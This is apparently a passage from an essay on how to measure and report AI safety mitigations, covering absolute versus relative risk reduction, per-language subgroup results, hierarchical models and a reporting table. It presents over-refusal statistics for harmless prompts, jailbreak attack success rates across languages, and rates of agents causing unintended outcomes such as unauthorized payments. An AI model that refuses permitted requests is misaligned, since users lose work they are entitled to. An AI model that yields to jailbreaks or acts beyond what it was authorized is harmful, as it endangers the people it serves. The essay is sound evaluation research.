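Harmful responses are measured as a share of harmful requests and over-refusals as a share of harmless ones, so the balance between them depends on the mix of requests. For Fable 5.1, the extra refusals outnumber the harmful responses prevented whenever fewer than about 6.5% of requests are harmful. The last column is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the harmless test prompts were all on sensitive subjects. The relative change in over-refusal for Fable 5.1 is undefined, because its rate started at zero.

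Safety alignment can also make answers worse without causing more refusals. Yoon and colleagues found that on two of their three sets of harmless prompts, alignment barely changed the refusal rate in most settings, yet a judge often preferred the unaligned model's answers, mainly because they were more useful and complete. Their Safety Cost captures this loss as a preference rate, so we can't subtract it from a Safety Gain measured in harmful responses. We would first have to decide how many slightly worse answers are as bad as one harmful answer.

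### The case for ratios, differences or both

The best argument for ratios is that they separate a mitigation's performance from the amount of harm that would occur without it. They may also carry over better from a benchmark to real traffic, at least for mitigations such as output filters, whose relative effect doesn't depend on the base rate. The weight edit to Llama-3.2-1B had an ARR of 11.2 points in Bengali, but on test prompts that were all harmful. If the base rate in real Bengali traffic were 0.5%, the ARR could not exceed 0.5 points, and an RRR of 20% would mean an ARR of 0.1 points.

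Absolute differences work better than ratios for adding up harm or weighing it against a cost. They also stay defined when a count is zero, and their size doesn't depend on whether the evaluator counts harmful or safe outputs. Andersen calls them particularly relevant to decision-making and public health, and cites a textbook view that a subgroup difference on the absolute scale reflects a real biological interaction between the subgroup's characteristic and the treatment. That view doesn't transfer well to filters, because a filter's ARR varies with the base rate even when its classifier works identically in every language.

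Reporting both relative and absolute reductions requires one extra column, and I can't find a good argument against it. The main risk is that a developer will compute both and put the more flattering one in the headline. The developer can remove most of that risk by naming the main scale before running the test and giving a reason for the choice. Andersen recommends that trialists report subgroups on both scales or, at a minimum, justify the one they use.

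Few trials use both relative and absolute scales in their subgroup analyses. Only one of the 28 trials in Andersen's review did. A larger review of trials published in 2010 in five major medical journals found 120 with a yes-or-no primary outcome and subgroup analyses. Of these, 106 used a relative scale, nine used an absolute scale and two used both.

The reviewers then tried to recalculate the subgroup effects in the 2010 trials on the other scale, but only 41 of the 120 trials had published the necessary counts. The conclusion changed in about seven of the 41 (17%). With so few trials, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 32%, and trials that publish full counts may not be typical. Readers of the other 79 trials could not tell whether the choice of scale mattered.

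### What the laboratories publish

Recent system cards, the safety reports that laboratories publish with new models, give even less information about subgroups than those trials did. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but pooled the seven languages into the single rates used above. If each language had the same number of prompts, the 0.47% of harmful responses on claude.ai could mean 0.47% in every language, or 3.3% in one and none in the other six. The discussion of the results is more specific about topics. It attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API to questions about illegal substances. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November.)

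Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, has one row for multilingual safety and gives every safety result as a change in percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The change in the main text-safety test was 0.10 points. That would equal half of the earlier model's violations if its rate was 0.2%, but only a hundredth if its rate was 10%. Without the earlier rate, readers can't work out the relative change or the new model's violation rate.

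OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down its main safety results by type of harm and has a separate set of tests for users under 18. OpenAI ran those tests with the protections for young users switched on, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in all six categories. Because both models had the protections, the scores don't measure how much the protections achieved.

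OpenAI also built several of its tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying an ARR from these tests by the number of monthly requests wouldn't give a sound estimate of how many failures the newer model prevents. Choosing prompts that earlier models failed on may also exaggerate the newer model's improvement.

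The same card includes one table of the kind needed for languages. OpenAI ran four models as office agents with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to pause and ask for the user's approval. The rates below are the shares of tests that ended in an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | ARR (points) | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
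| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 12.5 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.8 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 12% |

The policy reduced risk least for Astra on both scales, but Astra with the policy was still the safest of the four models. The third column is more useful to a developer choosing a model, and the last column to one trying to improve the policy. OpenAI published both rates, so readers can make either comparison.

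A single measure of how evenly a mitigation protects different languages cannot replace the separate rates for each language. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*, use the variance of attack success rates across languages as such a measure. One of their baselines is an ordinary written safety prompt, which they tested on openchat-3.5 with 100 harmful queries in each of five languages.

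| | English | Danish | Korean | Greek | Irish | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 63% | 60% | 76% | 38% | 41% | 203 |
| Safety prompt | 7% | 23% | 41% | 25% | 45% | 187 |

The prompt removed 89% of successful attacks in English and none in Irish, and the highest rate went from twice the lowest to more than six times the lowest. Yet the variance across languages fell slightly, which would suggest that the languages became more equal. Variance also falls when every rate falls by the same proportion, even though the ratios between languages stay the same.

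### A regression, a hierarchical model or a forest

For a few groups named in advance, a regression with interaction terms is enough. The evaluator can use an identity link to compare ARRs, or a log link with robust standard errors to compare risk ratios. If the only covariates are the mitigation and the groups, the regression adds only tests and intervals to the observed rates. It is more useful for adjusting for something else, such as a different mix of topics in each language.

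UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes Bayesian generalized linear models (GLMs) that estimate a model's performance and assess the judge's reliability at the same time. Bayesian models combine the data with a prior, a statement of how likely different values were beforehand.

Regression becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. Estimating a separate effect for each of eight languages takes seven interaction terms. If the evaluator also records five topics and six jailbreak techniques, there are 240 combinations, and estimating a separate effect for each takes 239 interaction terms. Most combinations would have too few harmful outputs for a usable estimate.

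A hierarchical model suits this case because small groups can borrow information from the others. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework of this type from the same institute, for evaluations that have a nested structure and cost too much to repeat many times. In a simple version for subgroup effects, the groups' true log risk ratios follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The model's estimate for a group is then approximately:

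w × (the group's own log risk ratio) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose a filter's typical risk ratio across 40 languages is 0.50 and τ is 0.3, so that about two-thirds of languages have a true ratio between 0.37 and 0.67. In two further languages, the filter appears to do nothing:

| Prompts | Harmful before and after | Own risk ratio | Weight on own data (w) | Model's estimate | Chance that the true ratio is above 0.8 |
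|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 and 8 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 80 and 80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 73% |

Under the model, the result from 100 prompts is mostly bad luck, while the result from 1,000 prompts is probably a failure. This is a reasonable guard against false alarms when someone searches many groups for the worst one. The model would also raise the English estimate after the weight edit above the observed zero, which suggests a perfect result.

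The model can hide a real failure in a small group. The 14% in the last column is more useful to a safety team than the estimate of 0.61, because it shows that the test hasn't ruled out a failure and that the language needs more prompts. Adding a predictor such as the amount of training text in each language also helps, because the model then compares a low-resource language mainly with similar ones.

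A hierarchical model also requires a choice of scale. On the log scale, it pulls estimates for small groups towards a common risk ratio, whereas with an identity link it would pull them towards a common ARR. If the average ARR were 15 points, the estimate for a language with a base rate of 8% could be pulled towards an impossible reduction. Estimates for smaller groups depend more on this choice.

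Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* also uses a hierarchical model to handle related prompts. The model groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. On benchmarks of resistance to attacks, it reduced the mean absolute error by between 4% and 73%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software built on conventional confidence intervals rather than Bayesian methods. It acknowledges that Bayesian methods are attractive for small samples and that a posterior probability, such as the 14% above, is closer to what practitioners already take a confidence interval to mean. It makes no recommendation for comparing two independent samples, which is what an evaluator has when two groups of users send different prompts.

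A forest is useful when the evaluator has many covariates and no good list of groups. A forest that splits on risk differences helps decide where to apply a mitigation, and one that splits on risk ratios helps find where it fails. Either kind needs at least a few hundred harmful outputs to find anything reliable, and any group it finds still needs to be tested on new prompts.

### A minimal reporting table

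Suppose the developer in the deployment example replays 100,000 real requests from each language, once with the mitigation and once without it. It could report the results like this:

| Group | Requests tested | Harmful before | Harmful after | ARR in points (95% interval) | RRR (95% interval) | Over-refusal before and after | Requests per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.11) | 90% (81% to 95%) | 0.1%, 0.3% | 900,000 |
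| B | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 0.60 (0.49 to 0.71) | 30% (25% to 35%) | 0.1%, 0.3% | 100,000 |

- The group column should list every group tested, including those with no apparent problem, so that readers know how many comparisons the developer made.
- The number of requests tested turns the counts into rates. It needs a note on where the requests came from, because rates on a set of jailbreaks say little about rates in ordinary use.
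- The counts of harmful outputs before and after are the essential columns. From these and the number tested, readers can calculate any effect measure, including the odds ratio and the safe-response ratio, as well as the rate that remains. They need a note on the judge's accuracy in each language, since at A's base rate a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses would raise about ten false alarms for every real harmful output.
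- The ARR and its interval show the benefit per request. The intervals here treat the two runs as independent.
- The RRR and its interval show how well the mitigation works on the harm that exists. A's interval is wider than B's because only ten harmful outputs remained.
- The over-refusal rates show the cost in the same unit as the ARR. If the developer measures them on a separate set of harmless prompts, it should give that number too.
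- The number of requests per month converts rates into harmful outputs prevented and remaining. A developer that doesn't want to publish its traffic could give each language's share of requests, which is enough to work out that B accounts for 94% of the harm that remains.
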